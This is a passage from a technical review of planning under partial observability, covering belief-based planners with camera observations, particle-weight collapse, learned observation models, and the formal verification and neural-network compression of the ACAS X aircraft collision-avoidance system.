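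Theorists have therefore looked for classes of POMDP that exclude such locks. A typical condition is that different beliefs always produce noticeably different distributions of observations, so that the sensors provide some information about every part of the state. Under this condition, some algorithms can provably learn a near-optimal policy from a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the horizon and the numbers of states, actions and observations. Most of these algorithms estimate an explicit model and plan with it, so they resemble belief-based planners more than a network trained from pixels.

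Neither kind of result is very informative about a particular deep network. The lock shows that some problems are too hard for any learner, but traffic may not be one of them. The positive theorems apply to specific algorithms on problems with a manageable number of states, and their constants depend on properties of the environment that nobody has measured. Q-learning provably converges when it stores a separate number for each action in each fully observed state and keeps trying every action in every state. That proof does not cover a network that uses the same weights for all situations and sees only part of the state.

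Once training is over, engineers can measure the policy's value. If total rewards lie between −40 and 40, the average over 10,000 independent simulated runs is within about 1.1 of the policy's true value in the simulator, with 95 per cent confidence. This holds for any controller, and the bound is much tighter than the one the particle theorem gave for a problem of the same size. The measurement alone does not show how far the policy is from the best one. To bound that gap, an engineer needs an upper bound on the best value, such as the one HSVI computes, and can subtract the measured value from it. The missing-probability bounds of Barenboim and Indelman also hold for any fixed policy, and Massas and Indelman state that theirs certify a policy's value regardless of how it was obtained.

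Optimality guarantees thus depend more on having an explicit model than on whether a planner chose the actions. In practice this still favours planners, because designers often turn to end-to-end learning when nobody can write down an observation model. With only a simulator, the easiest upper bound on performance to estimate is the value of a controller that sees the full state, and this bound is loose wherever hidden information matters. On Light Dark, such a controller would go straight to the goal without the detour to the light. Even a network with the best possible policy would fall well short of that bound, and its engineers could not tell whether the gap came from a flawed policy or from the lack of information.

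## Why camera images defeat most belief-based planners

When designers lack an observation model, it is often because the sensor is a camera. Schäfers and colleagues write that belief-based planners "currently cannot deal with massive observation spaces". Even a colour camera image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are $256^{3072}$, or about $10^{7398}$, possible observations. Yet the particle theorem of Lim and colleagues contains no term for the number of possible observations, and they call this its most remarkable feature.

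The two statements are compatible. The number of possible images stops only planners that have to list every observation. Planners that sample observations avoid this problem, but they still have to calculate how probable an image is in each state, keep enough particles to represent the belief, and finish in time to act. Lim and colleagues write that their algorithms perform well when observations have few dimensions, and that tree search is harder when observations have many.

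### Too many images to list

An exact algorithm represents each plan by its alpha-vector. To make the plans one step longer, it chooses a first action and then, for every possible observation, one of the existing plans to follow it. With $|A|$ actions, $|V|$ existing vectors and $|Z|$ observations, this can create

$$|A|\,|V|^{|Z|}$$

new vectors. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, a survey, consider exact algorithms suitable for problems with up to a few dozen states. Two actions, ten vectors and five observations already give $2 \times 10^5$, or 200,000, vectors, and one more step can give $6 \times 10^{26}$. With the small colour image as the observation, two existing plans would produce at least 2 to the power of $10^{7398}$ new ones.

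HSVI and SARSOP keep far fewer vectors. But to improve the plan at even one belief, they must find the best continuation after every possible observation, which no computer can do for $10^{7398}$ images.

The right response is the same for most of those images, so a planner could treat them as a group. Single distance readings are easy to group because a designer can divide their range into intervals. Schäfers and colleagues point out that it is difficult to find a grouping of images that loses little information. A rule that separated every photograph of a green light from every photograph of a red light would already be a complete perception system.

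### Observations that never repeat

Online planners sample observations, so they don't need a list of all possible ones. But as with continuous sensors, each simulated observation opens a new branch with a single particle in it. Digital images are discrete, but two simulated images will almost never match in all 3,072 values. Lim and colleagues attribute POMCP's very shallow search trees and poor score on the Laser Tag task to the task's roughly one million possible sensor readings, which is far fewer than the number of possible images.

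Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, distinguished two faults in such planners. One is that the tree grows wide instead of deep. Progressive widening corrects this by limiting an action to $kN^{\alpha}$ branches after $N$ visits, where $k$ and $\alpha$ are settings. If $k$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is one half, an action tried 10,000 times has 100 branches, averaging 100 visits each.

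This correction leaves the other fault in place. Each branch still stores only one state, and every simulation that enters an existing branch continues from it. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a slightly modified version of the widened planner converges to the wrong answer, the QMDP value, which is the reward a controller could expect if it were going to see the full state after its next action. A controller with that expectation never gives up reward to gain information, because it expects to learn everything one step later anyway. Extra computing time only brings the planner closer to the wrong value, and does so very slowly. At a horizon of three steps, halving the error bound takes about eight million times as many simulations.

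Their remedy is POMCPOW, which combines widening with weights. Each simulation that enters a branch adds a new state to the particles there, weighted by the probability of the branch's observation in that state. Suppose the observation is a position reading of 4.2 and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1. A particle at position 4 gets a weight of 0.39, and a particle at position 7 gets 0.008. The planner draws one particle according to these weights and continues the simulation from it. Because each visit adds a particle, branches that the search visits often acquire detailed beliefs.

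Other planners use the same weights differently, including two that Lim and colleagues describe. DESPOT-α adds weighting to DESPOT and uses alpha-vectors to share value estimates between neighbouring branches, while AdaOPS merges branches with similar observations. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) uses clusters of observations to compute a policy in advance, for robots with too little power or time to plan while operating.

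Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested their planner on tasks that require different amounts of information. The scores are average rewards, with one second of planning per step.

| Planner | Light Dark (one reading per step) | Sub Hunt (eight readings per step) | Lane changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| POMCP with widening but no weights | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
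| POMCP with readings sorted into intervals | 61.1 | 28.0 | not run |

On Light Dark, the planners without weights went straight to the goal instead of going to the light first. Sorting the readings into intervals fixed this completely when there was one reading per step, but it did not help on Sub Hunt, where there were eight. In the lane-changing task, the car could see every vehicle's position and speed and only had to infer how each driver tended to behave. It could do this by watching, without taking extra actions, so ignoring the value of information did not hurt DESPOT, which outperformed the other planners. A planner's weakness with continuous observations therefore matters most in tasks where the controller must act specifically to gather information.

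### The missing observation model

The weights come from the observation model $O(z \mid s)$. POMCP and DESPOT can search without this model because they need only a simulator that produces sample observations, but they fail when images never repeat. The planners that can handle such images need the probability of a particular image given the state. A realistic camera simulator can draw a street with a red light any number of times, but it does not calculate this probability.

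Calculating that probability requires knowing how often every combination of sunlight, dirt on the lens, parked cars and advertising boards occurs, then adding up the frequencies of all the combinations that would have produced exactly those pixels. Schäfers and colleagues consider this intractable. They note that particle-filter planners such as AdaOPS still need full knowledge of the observation function, a requirement the researchers call unrealistic for images.

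Sunberg and Kochenderfer anticipated the objection that their planners need an observation model. They replied that ordinary particle filters need one too and are widely used in robotics, that an approximate model may be good enough, and that any planner must have some way to judge whether a state fits an observation. This defence is convincing for sonar or laser range-finders, where a designer can calculate the expected distance from the geometry and add a simple formula for the noise. Cameras have no such formula, so the model has to be learned from data.

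In *VOiLA*, Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to supply the particle filter's weights, as Deglurkar and colleagues had done. The network takes a state, an action and an image, and returns a score. During training, it scores all 10,000 combinations of states and images from a batch of, say, 100 matching examples produced by a simulator. Training raises the scores of the 100 true matches relative to the others. The exponential of the score becomes roughly proportional to the probability of the image in that state, which is sufficient because a particle filter rescales its weights.

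Hoerger and colleagues used their planner to steer a simulated four-legged robot with a 32-by-32-pixel colour camera past two walls whose positions it did not know. They trained the models on 50,000 simulated steps in two arrangements of the walls. The robot then reached its goal in 84 to 98 per cent of runs in each of five arrangements, three of them new. Planners can work with some images, although these were tiny and came from a simulator. The observation model is also a trained network, and nobody has proved how accurate it is.

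### When one particle takes all the weight

Particle weighting can fail even if the probabilities are exact. Suppose a belief contains two particles, and each of the 3,072 values in an image is 10 per cent more probable under the first than under the second. If the values are independent, the whole image is $1.1^{3072}$, or about $10^{127}$, times more probable under the first particle, so that particle receives practically all the weight.

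Giving one particle all the weight would be correct if that particle were the true state, since a clear image can be enough to determine the robot's position. But a few hundred particles spread over a continuous space will almost never include the exact true state. If one particle is half a metre from the robot's true position and the rest are a metre away, the nearest one gets all the weight, and the planner treats a wrong position as certain. Pixels are also not independent, because one shadow can darken hundreds of them at once. A model that ignores this counts the same shadow hundreds of times, which makes the resulting belief far too confident.

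Statisticians have studied the problem in general, partly for weather forecasting. According to *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017), the logarithms of the particles' likelihoods typically behave like draws from a bell curve whose standard deviation $\sigma$ grows with the square root of the number of dimensions $d$ of the observation. With $N$ particles, the ratio of the largest weight to the second largest is then roughly

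$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln N}}\right)$$

If $\sigma$ is the square root of 3,072, or about 55, the ratio is around 3 million for 1,000 particles and around 38,000 for a million particles. Preventing the collapse requires a number of particles that grows exponentially with $d$. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) gives rigorous conditions for the collapse when errors are bell-shaped. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008) concludes that brute-force particle filters will fail in high-dimensional systems and that reducing the number of dimensions first is essential.

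The same effect enters the theorem of Lim and colleagues through the divergence constant, which limits how far observations can raise the probability of a sequence of states. This constant can be much smaller than the ratio between two particles. If there are only two possible states, equally likely, a single image can at most double the probability of either, so the constant cannot exceed 2, even when the ratio is $10^{127}$. For a traffic light with three equally likely colours, it cannot exceed 3. But if a robot could be anywhere in a hall of 20 by 20 metres, and one image narrows its position down to a square centimetre, the constant is about 4 million. When the constant is large, the number of particles that the theorem requires grows with its square, so the small problem worked through earlier would need about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ particles instead of about $10^8$.

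The theorem's guarantee therefore does not depend on how many images are possible, but it depends strongly on how much one image reveals. A sharper camera makes the guarantee harder to obtain. An image that only has to distinguish three colours of light is easy to handle in this respect, however many pixels it has.

Several remedies exist, but each has a drawback. Most particle filters resample, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones, but copies of a wrong particle are just as wrong until random movement spreads them out. Hoerger and colleagues divide the network's scores by a "temperature" before turning them into weights. At the higher of their two settings, 1.25, an observation that favours one state over another by a factor of 10 counts as a factor of 6.3. More particles then keep a usable weight, but the result no longer follows Bayes' rule, and a ratio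 of $10^{127}$ would still be about $10^{102}$. The method can work only if the trained network's scores favour one state over another much less strongly than a pixel-by-pixel calculation would.

*How to avoid the curse of dimensionality* (2017) traces the exponential growth to the particle weights. It shows that filters can avoid this growth by weighting all particles equally and using each observation to move them towards plausible states. But this requires knowing how observations depend on the state, so it doesn't help an engineer who has no model of the camera.

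### Running a network inside the search

A controller that only tracks its belief uses the observation model once per particle for each real image. A planner also uses it throughout the search, for possible future images. In *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023) judged learned models of visual observations too computationally demanding for planning on board a robot.

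Hoerger and colleagues first trained diffusion models, which produce a sample by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. On their laptop, these models generated about 8,200 next states or 18,000 observations per second, so a search that needs 500,000 of each would take about 89 seconds per decision, and their planner had only one second. They then trained compact networks to imitate the diffusion models in a single step. These networks were up to 105 times faster and would finish the same search in about one second.

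Two other choices made planning faster. During the search, the planner samples a short numerical code that stands for an image instead of generating the full image. It also stores the whole search tree as arrays, so that a graphics processor can run tens of thousands of simulations at once. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) introduced this method and reports that it is at least 20 times more efficient than an earlier parallel planner. The faster planner loses some accuracy because its compact networks do not reproduce the diffusion models exactly, and the error was larger for observations than for states. Planning is also still slower than running a learned policy, which took a hundredth of a second per step in the same experiments.

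### What a simpler model can cost

Lev-Yehudi and colleagues asked how much a planner can lose if it searches with a cheap observation model $q$ and saves the expensive one, $p$, for updating the belief after real observations. They measure the difference between the models in a state $s$ by adding up the gaps between their probabilities for every observation:

$$\Delta(s) = \sum_{z} \big|\,p(z \mid s) - q(z \mid s)\,\big|$$

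For continuous observations, an integral replaces the sum. $\Delta$ is twice the usual total variation distance, so it runs from 0 for identical models to 2 for models that never produce the same observation. If a siren detector fires with probability 0.9 under one model and 0.875 under the other, the probabilities of an alarm and of silence each differ by 0.025, so $\Delta$ is 0.05.

For any fixed policy, the values computed with the two models then satisfy

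$$|V_p - V_q| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{D} V_i^{\max}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s_i)\big]$$

where $D$ is the horizon, $V_i^{\max}$ is the largest absolute value that the rewards from step $i$ onwards can add up to, and the expectation covers the states the policy may reach. The reasoning is fairly simple. At each step, the cheap model puts a share $\Delta/2$ of the probability on the wrong observations. A wrong observation can at worst turn the best possible future into the worst, a change of $2V_i^{\max}$. The product of the two is $V_i^{\max}\Delta$, and the bound adds these products up over the steps.

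Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.05 at each of ten steps and no value exceeds 100 in magnitude. The bound is then $10 \times 100 \times 0.05 = 50$. Values in this problem can differ by at most 200, so a barely noticeable change to a single detector leaves a quarter of the full range uncertain. If each step can add at most 10, the largest remaining total falls from 100 at the first step to 10 at the last, and the bound tightens to 27.5.

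For images, the bound is useless unless the two models are almost identical. Suppose both models treat the 3,072 values as independent with Gaussian noise, and the simplified model's mean for each value is off by a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. That error is too small to see in a single pixel, but over the whole image the errors accumulate to a $\Delta$ of about 1.67. The bound for ten steps is then 1,670, more than eight times the largest possible difference.

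Lev-Yehudi and colleagues tested their method on an observation much more compact than a camera image, a noisy reading of a robot's position on a flat map. Near a row of beacons, the slow model was a mixture of 1,126 bell curves, and the fast model replaced them with one. Before the robot set out, they measured $\Delta$ at many sampled positions. During planning, they weighted these stored values by the chance of reaching each position, so the search never called the slow model. Planning was much faster, even with the extra work of computing the bound.

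A cautious planner that maximised the estimated value minus the bound tended to steer away from the beacons, because the two models differed only there. Yet the robot's position readings were most accurate near the beacons, so caution about the model can drive a controller away from the information it needs. The bound also assumes that the more computationally demanding model is correct. With a camera, that model would be a trained network, and the bound would not account for its errors.

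### Planning from a list of objects

Most robots that plan with beliefs keep images out of the planner. Lauri and colleagues report that using images directly as observations would take too much computation, so designers reduce them to a few features, such as the positions of landmarks or the outlines of objects on a table. In a car, separate software detects other road users, tracks them from frame to frame and gives the planner a list of them. A list of 20 road users, with two coordinates and two components of velocity for each, contains 80 numbers, compared with about 6.2 million in one high-definition colour frame.

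The survey describes a planner by Bai and colleagues (2015) for driving among pedestrians, which treats the pedestrians' positions and velocities as fully observed and only their intentions as hidden. Suppose the planner gives a pedestrian a 0.3 chance of wanting to cross, and the tracker reports a turn towards the kerb. If people who want to cross make such a turn with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.1, the belief rises to 0.72. The designer can specify both probabilities, the computer can evaluate them instantly, and no single reading eliminates all but one particle. Other driving planners in the survey reduce each car's movements to a choice among a few paths, or mark vehicles behind a building as hidden. The lane-changing test of Sunberg and Kochenderfer also gave the planner exact positions.

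The drawback is that the tracker's mistakes carry over to the planner. If the tracker misses a pedestrian and the planner treats the list as complete, no state in its model contains that pedestrian. The planner then gives the pedestrian's presence a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. A designer can guard against this by including states with undetected people, but must then estimate how often the tracker misses someone, in fog as well as in clear weather.

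Overconfidence is harder to notice. The car at the intersection gains 10 by crossing safely and loses 100 by crossing when it should not. If only the colour of the light is in doubt and an image classifier reports green with 99 per cent confidence, the planner computes an expected reward of 8.9 and crosses. But if the classifier is right in only 80 per cent of such cases, the true expected reward is −12. According to Schäfers and colleagues, the confidence scores of image classifiers often do not match their accuracy. They apply a standard correction called temperature scaling, which makes the scores less extreme without changing their order. Engineers have to fit this correction on sample images, and it may no longer be right when conditions change.

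More images can make the error worse. A planner normally assumes that observations are independent given the state. Starting from even odds, two frames that each support green by 99 to 1 therefore reduce the computed risk to about one in 10,000, and three reduce it to about one in a million. But the planner's observation model leaves out glare on the lens. If glare caused the mistake in the first frame, it probably caused it in the others too, and the true risk is still close to one in five.

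A list of objects also omits anything its designers did not think to include. A pedestrian's glance at the car or a ball rolling out between parked vehicles may be visible in the image but missing from the list. An end-to-end network could in principle learn to use such cues. Any optimality theorem for the planner takes the list as its starting point rather than the scene itself. After an accident, an investigator could find a probability of, say, 99 per cent in the planner's records, but would have to examine a neural network to learn how it was produced.

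### Limits that a better camera model would not remove

Large state spaces are a separate matter from large observation spaces. Sampling planners can handle enormous numbers of states, but they have trouble when many parts of the state are uncertain at once, even if every observation is a single number. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) explains that the estimated values then vary widely from one simulation to the next, so the planner has to run many more simulations before it can rely on the average.

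Continuous actions are another limit. A planner can sample observations because the environment determines them, but it has to search for good actions. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) describes continuous actions as much more difficult to accommodate, and the particle theorem of Lim and colleagues assumes a finite number of actions. In their tests, AdaOPS could not run on the version of VDP Tag that allows movement in any direction. POMCPOW, which adds new actions gradually, scored 26.3 there, well ahead of Sparse-PFT.

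Long horizons would be difficult even with perfect sensors. With six actions there are about $5 \times 10^{11}$ sequences of 15 actions, before the planner considers any observations. Designers usually respond by having the planner work in larger steps. The robot of Hoerger and colleagues chose among six commands, such as walking forward or turning left, and each command lasted two seconds. A separate controller, trained beforehand, moved the legs.

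## Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance: the planner's table and the networks that compress it

Aircraft collision avoidance lacks most of the difficulties of planning from images because the sensors provide positions and speeds, the controller chooses among a few kinds of advice, and the system is most active in the last minute before a possible collision. Researchers have proved a good deal about one such planner, ACAS X, and about neural networks that approximate planners like it.

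The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, a system of hand-written rules that large airliners must carry. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advisories, such as an instruction to climb at at least 1,500 feet per minute. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns.

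### A table computed backwards from the collision

The vertical table describes an encounter with five variables: the altitude of the other aircraft (the "intruder") relative to the aircraft carrying the system (the "ownship"), the vertical speeds of both, the previous advisory, and $\tau$, the time until they lose horizontal separation. Vertical advice cannot change the horizontal geometry, so the designers reduced it to $\tau$. Including the previous advisory lets the planner penalise changing the advisory.

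The transition model treats the intruder's acceleration and the pilot's delay in complying with an advisory as random, with the acceleration following a bell curve centred on zero. The penalties are large for a collision and smaller for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Without the smaller penalties, the planner would alert the pilot whenever an advisory reduced the risk even slightly.

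Dynamic programming starts at $\tau = 0$, where the outcome is certain, and works backwards. In a toy example with invented numbers, the intruder's relative altitude changes each second by −1, 0 or +1 steps of 100 feet, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Advice to descend adds one step, advice to climb subtracts one, and either carries a penalty of 1 per second. A relative altitude of zero at $\tau = 0$ is a collision and carries a penalty of 100.

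One second before that, suppose the intruder is one step above. Silence leaves a one-in-four chance of a collision and is worth −25. Advice to descend removes the risk and is worth −1. If the difference is zero, the best advice is worth −26, and if it is two steps, silence is worth 0. Now go back another second, again with the intruder one step above. Silence is worth

$$0.25 \times (-26) + 0.5 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 0 = -7$$

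while advice to descend is worth −1.25 and advice to climb −14.5. With the intruder two steps above, silence is worth −0.25 and beats descending at −1, so the system waits to see what happens.

ACAS X does the same calculation on a large grid of states and stores a score for every advisory in every state. The resulting policy includes choices that a person writing rules might not have thought of. For example, when neither climbing nor descending can prevent a collision, the optimal choice is to give no advisory, because an advisory would add a penalty without changing the outcome.

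### Averaging the scores over the belief

The table holds scores for known states, but in flight the system has only noisy estimates. Its tracking software therefore supplies a belief, in the form of a set of particles $s_i$ with weights $b(s_i)$. If $Q(s_i, a)$ is the table's score for advisory $a$ in state $s_i$, interpolated between grid points where necessary, the system chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s_i)\, Q(s_i, a)$$

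This rule is called QMDP. The table's scores are computed as if the controller will see the full state from the next step on, so the rule yields the same QMDP value that some online planners converge to by mistake. The designers of ACAS X chose the rule deliberately, because it reduces planning in flight to looking up numbers and averaging them.

In the toy problem, QMDP can wait too long to act. Suppose that two seconds before horizontal separation is lost, the intruder is equally likely to be one step above or below. The average score is −7 for silence and about −7.9 for either climbing or descending, so QMDP stays silent. But the score of −7 is correct only if the system will know the intruder's position a second later. If no better reading arrives, the best remaining choice is worth about −22.9, whereas descending immediately and continuing to descend would have been worth −14.5.

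This flaw probably matters less in the air than it did on the Light Dark task. The intruder's transponder keeps replying whatever the advisory, so the controller has little reason to manoeuvre just to gather information. But new readings do not always remove the uncertainty. Katz, Moss and colleagues note that errors in the intruder's estimated direction persist from one reading to the next.

ACAS X is therefore a belief-based planner, but its policy is not an optimal solution of the POMDP, and the optimality theorems for algorithms such as HSVI and DESPOT do not apply to it. The system also adjusts the scores in flight with "online costs", for instance to avoid advising a descent near the ground or to coordinate with the other aircraft.

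### Regions where an advisory is provably safe

A table that maximises expected reward can still contain dangerous advice. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the ACAS X developers to look for such advice in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They wanted to rule out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. No system can always prevent these, since two aircraft may already be too close to manoeuvre. The researchers therefore worked out, for each advisory, the positions and speeds from which following it is certain to avoid a near mid-air collision.

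The model of the encounter is a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions (the advisories) with continuous motion. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The ownship's pilot does not turn and, after an ordinary advisory, changes vertical speed with an acceleration of at least $g/4$. In the simplest version, the pilot reacts immediately.

Suppose the advisory is to climb at a speed of at least $v_{lo}$, the current vertical speed is $v$, and $a$ is the minimum acceleration. The lowest path the ownship can take while obeying is a parabola followed by a straight line:

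$$h(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{a}{2}t^2 + vt & \text{until } t = (v_{lo}-v)/a \\ v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{after that} \end{cases}$$

The advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below this path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally. A pilot who climbs harder only increases the margin. For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and approaching each other at 800 feet per second, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The ownship is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is provably safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot may take five seconds to respond, and may accelerate downwards at $g/3$ in the meantime, the required starting distance rises to about 24,300 feet.

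The researchers proved in KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about hybrid systems, that no near-collision can occur in the model if every advisory satisfies its safety condition. They wrote each condition in two forms and proved them equivalent. The first refers to every future moment, as above, which makes the proof easier. The second is a set of inequalities about the present state, which a computer can check quickly. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original proof took people hundreds of hours and presents a method that derives the second form automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the safe regions as a test case for transferring a proof from one form to the other.

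### Comparing the safe regions with the table

Jeannin and colleagues then checked the advisory at all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the ACAS X table. Assuming a three-second pilot delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3 per cent of the points), where the table's advisory is not provably safe but another advisory is. The remaining 97.7 per cent includes both safe points and points where no advisory could be proved safe. The 2.3 per cent is not the chance of bad advice in flight, because the grid is finer in dangerous areas and includes many situations that rarely occur.

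In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 1,200 feet above it, is descending at the same rate. If neither changed course, they would cross in altitude well before they met and then pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table advises the pilot not to climb. The ownship levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two come within 100 feet. The researchers traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, and the developers began to improve it.

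Many other counterexamples may be harmless, because the model assumed that the pilot would follow one advisory forever, while ACAS X often issues a better one a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) added "safeable" regions, where an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still guarantee safety. The paper calls its check of the table a thorough test but "not a verification", because it covered only the grid points, and ACAS X interpolates the scores between them. Suppose climbing, staying level and descending score 0, −3 and −10 at one point, and −10, −3 and 0 at the next. Halfway between, they score −5, −3 and −5, so the system advises staying level, which was not the best choice at either point.

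The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of the state and ignored online costs, so it tested the table without the belief-weighted average that makes ACAS X a POMDP planner. The 2015 paper suggests adding the safe regions to the system itself, for instance by replacing an advisory that fails the check.

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is another serious limitation. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, instead modelled an encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. In the basic form, the ownship's pilot picks an acceleration, and the intruder's pilot then picks one that may interfere. Cleaveland and colleagues derived conditions under which the ownship can always avoid a collision, however the intruder responds. They had to limit the intruder's acceleration, because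 no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. These theorems establish that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that the ACAS X table recommends it.

### From hundreds of gigabytes to a few megabytes

The turning advice of ACAS Xu needs a larger table because it depends on seven variables: the distance and direction of the intruder, its relative heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The designers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores changed smoothly. It still contained 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 GB, while older certified aircraft computers had room for about 120 MB.

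Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table. It takes the seven variables as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The network has about 600,000 parameters and takes up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the reduced table's size. It learned by copying a planner's scores, without trial and error or raw sensor data, so it is not end-to-end reinforcement learning.

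Small errors can change the advice when two advisories have almost the same score. The researchers therefore penalised the network more heavily for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other. This raised the share of the table's turning advisories that the network preserved from 72 to 74 per cent with an ordinary penalty to between 90 and 94 per cent. A network that output only the best advisory would have been easier to train, but the belief-weighted average needs all the scores.

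The single network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 smaller ones of about the same total size. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. The difference, about 21 near-collisions out of more than 1,400, is too small to show that either version is safer. The networks reversed their advice slightly more often. An earlier set of small networks had a clearly higher rate, 1.846 in 10,000, until the researchers changed the training data.

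### How Reluplex checks a network

Simulations can miss a dangerous input that lies between the tested ones. The Reluplex algorithm can rule such inputs out because the networks consist of simple units. Each internal unit computes a weighted sum $x$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, x)$. A unit is therefore either "off", with output zero, or "on", with output $x$. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a set of linear equations.

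Take a tiny network with one input and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$$

and suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. Reluplex looks for a counterexample, an input with $y > 1$. If both units are off, $y$ is 0. If only the first is on, $y$ equals $x$, which is at most 1 in this case. If both are on, $y$ is $x - (x - 1) = 1$. The second unit cannot be on while the first is off. None of the cases contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every possible input.

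Each of the 45 small networks has 270 units, which can be on or off in $2^{270}$, or about $10^{81}$, combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by first solving the linear equations with the standard simplex method and splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Even so, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

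Researchers used Reluplex to prove ten properties of networks trained on an early ACAS Xu table. Two of these were that the system always alerts when an intruder is directly ahead and that it advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls these properties "only sanity checks". Each property concerns a single decision, but a series of individually sensible decisions can still end in a collision.

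### Following the network through a whole encounter

To prove safety over time, Julian and Kochenderfer combined checks of the network with a model of how aircraft move. Parts of ACAS X were not public, so they built two simplified systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, inspired by early versions of ACAS X, and trained small networks on their tables. The VerticalCAS networks gave the table's advisory 94.9 per cent of the time, and the HorizontalCAS networks did so 97.9 per cent of the time.

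The method divides all possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, the tool ReluVal finds every advisory the network could give there. The method then calculates every cell the aircraft could be in one second later, given any of those advisories and any acceleration within set limits. This step is repeated until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If that set contains no near-collision, none can occur in the model. The calculation includes some movements that are impossible in reality, so a failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe.

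The VerticalCAS proof for intruders in level flight required 653,600 cells and about five and a half hours of processor time. With the tightest limits on acceleration, the aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. Relaxing the limits by 5 feet per second squared reduced this minimum to 101 feet, just enough to avoid a near-collision, and relaxing them by 6 made the proof fail.

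The proofs also failed under other changes. When the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, VerticalCAS could keep reversing its advice until a near-collision became reachable. Preventing a second reversal restored safety. The researchers could not prove HorizontalCAS safe when both aircraft flew at the same speed. They also could not prove it safe when position estimates were off by up to 5 per cent of the distance, because the network could again keep reversing its advice.

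This worst-case method treats a wildly improbable series of accelerations the same as a likely one. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculated an upper bound on the probability of a near-collision instead. For a cell $c$, let $A_c$ be the set of advisories the network could give there, $p_i$ the probability of the $i$th pattern of accelerations, and $C_i$ the cells that could follow from it. The bound is

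$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} P(c')$$

Cells that contain a near-collision have $P = 1$. The two maximums take the worst advisory and the worst position within each cell, so large cells make the bound too pessimistic. In a simplified test, the first bound was 1, which is trivial because no probability exceeds 1. Splitting the critical cells into smaller ones reduced the bound to 0.0268 without any change to the network.

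For VerticalCAS with all its variables, the calculation took about ten days and proved that the probability of a near-collision is below 0.0605 from any position 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. This is an upper bound for the worst starting position, in a model where the ownship accelerates against the advice it receives a fifth of the time. It is not an estimate of the risk in an airliner, where 6 per cent would be unacceptable. The same analysis of the original table gave slightly lower probabilities, but without a guarantee because it interpolated between grid points.

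### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues guarantee a match with the table in another way. They run the network on every grid point and store the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. They call the network combined with this list of exceptions a safety net. In use, the controller checks the list first and uses the network only if the current state is not on it.

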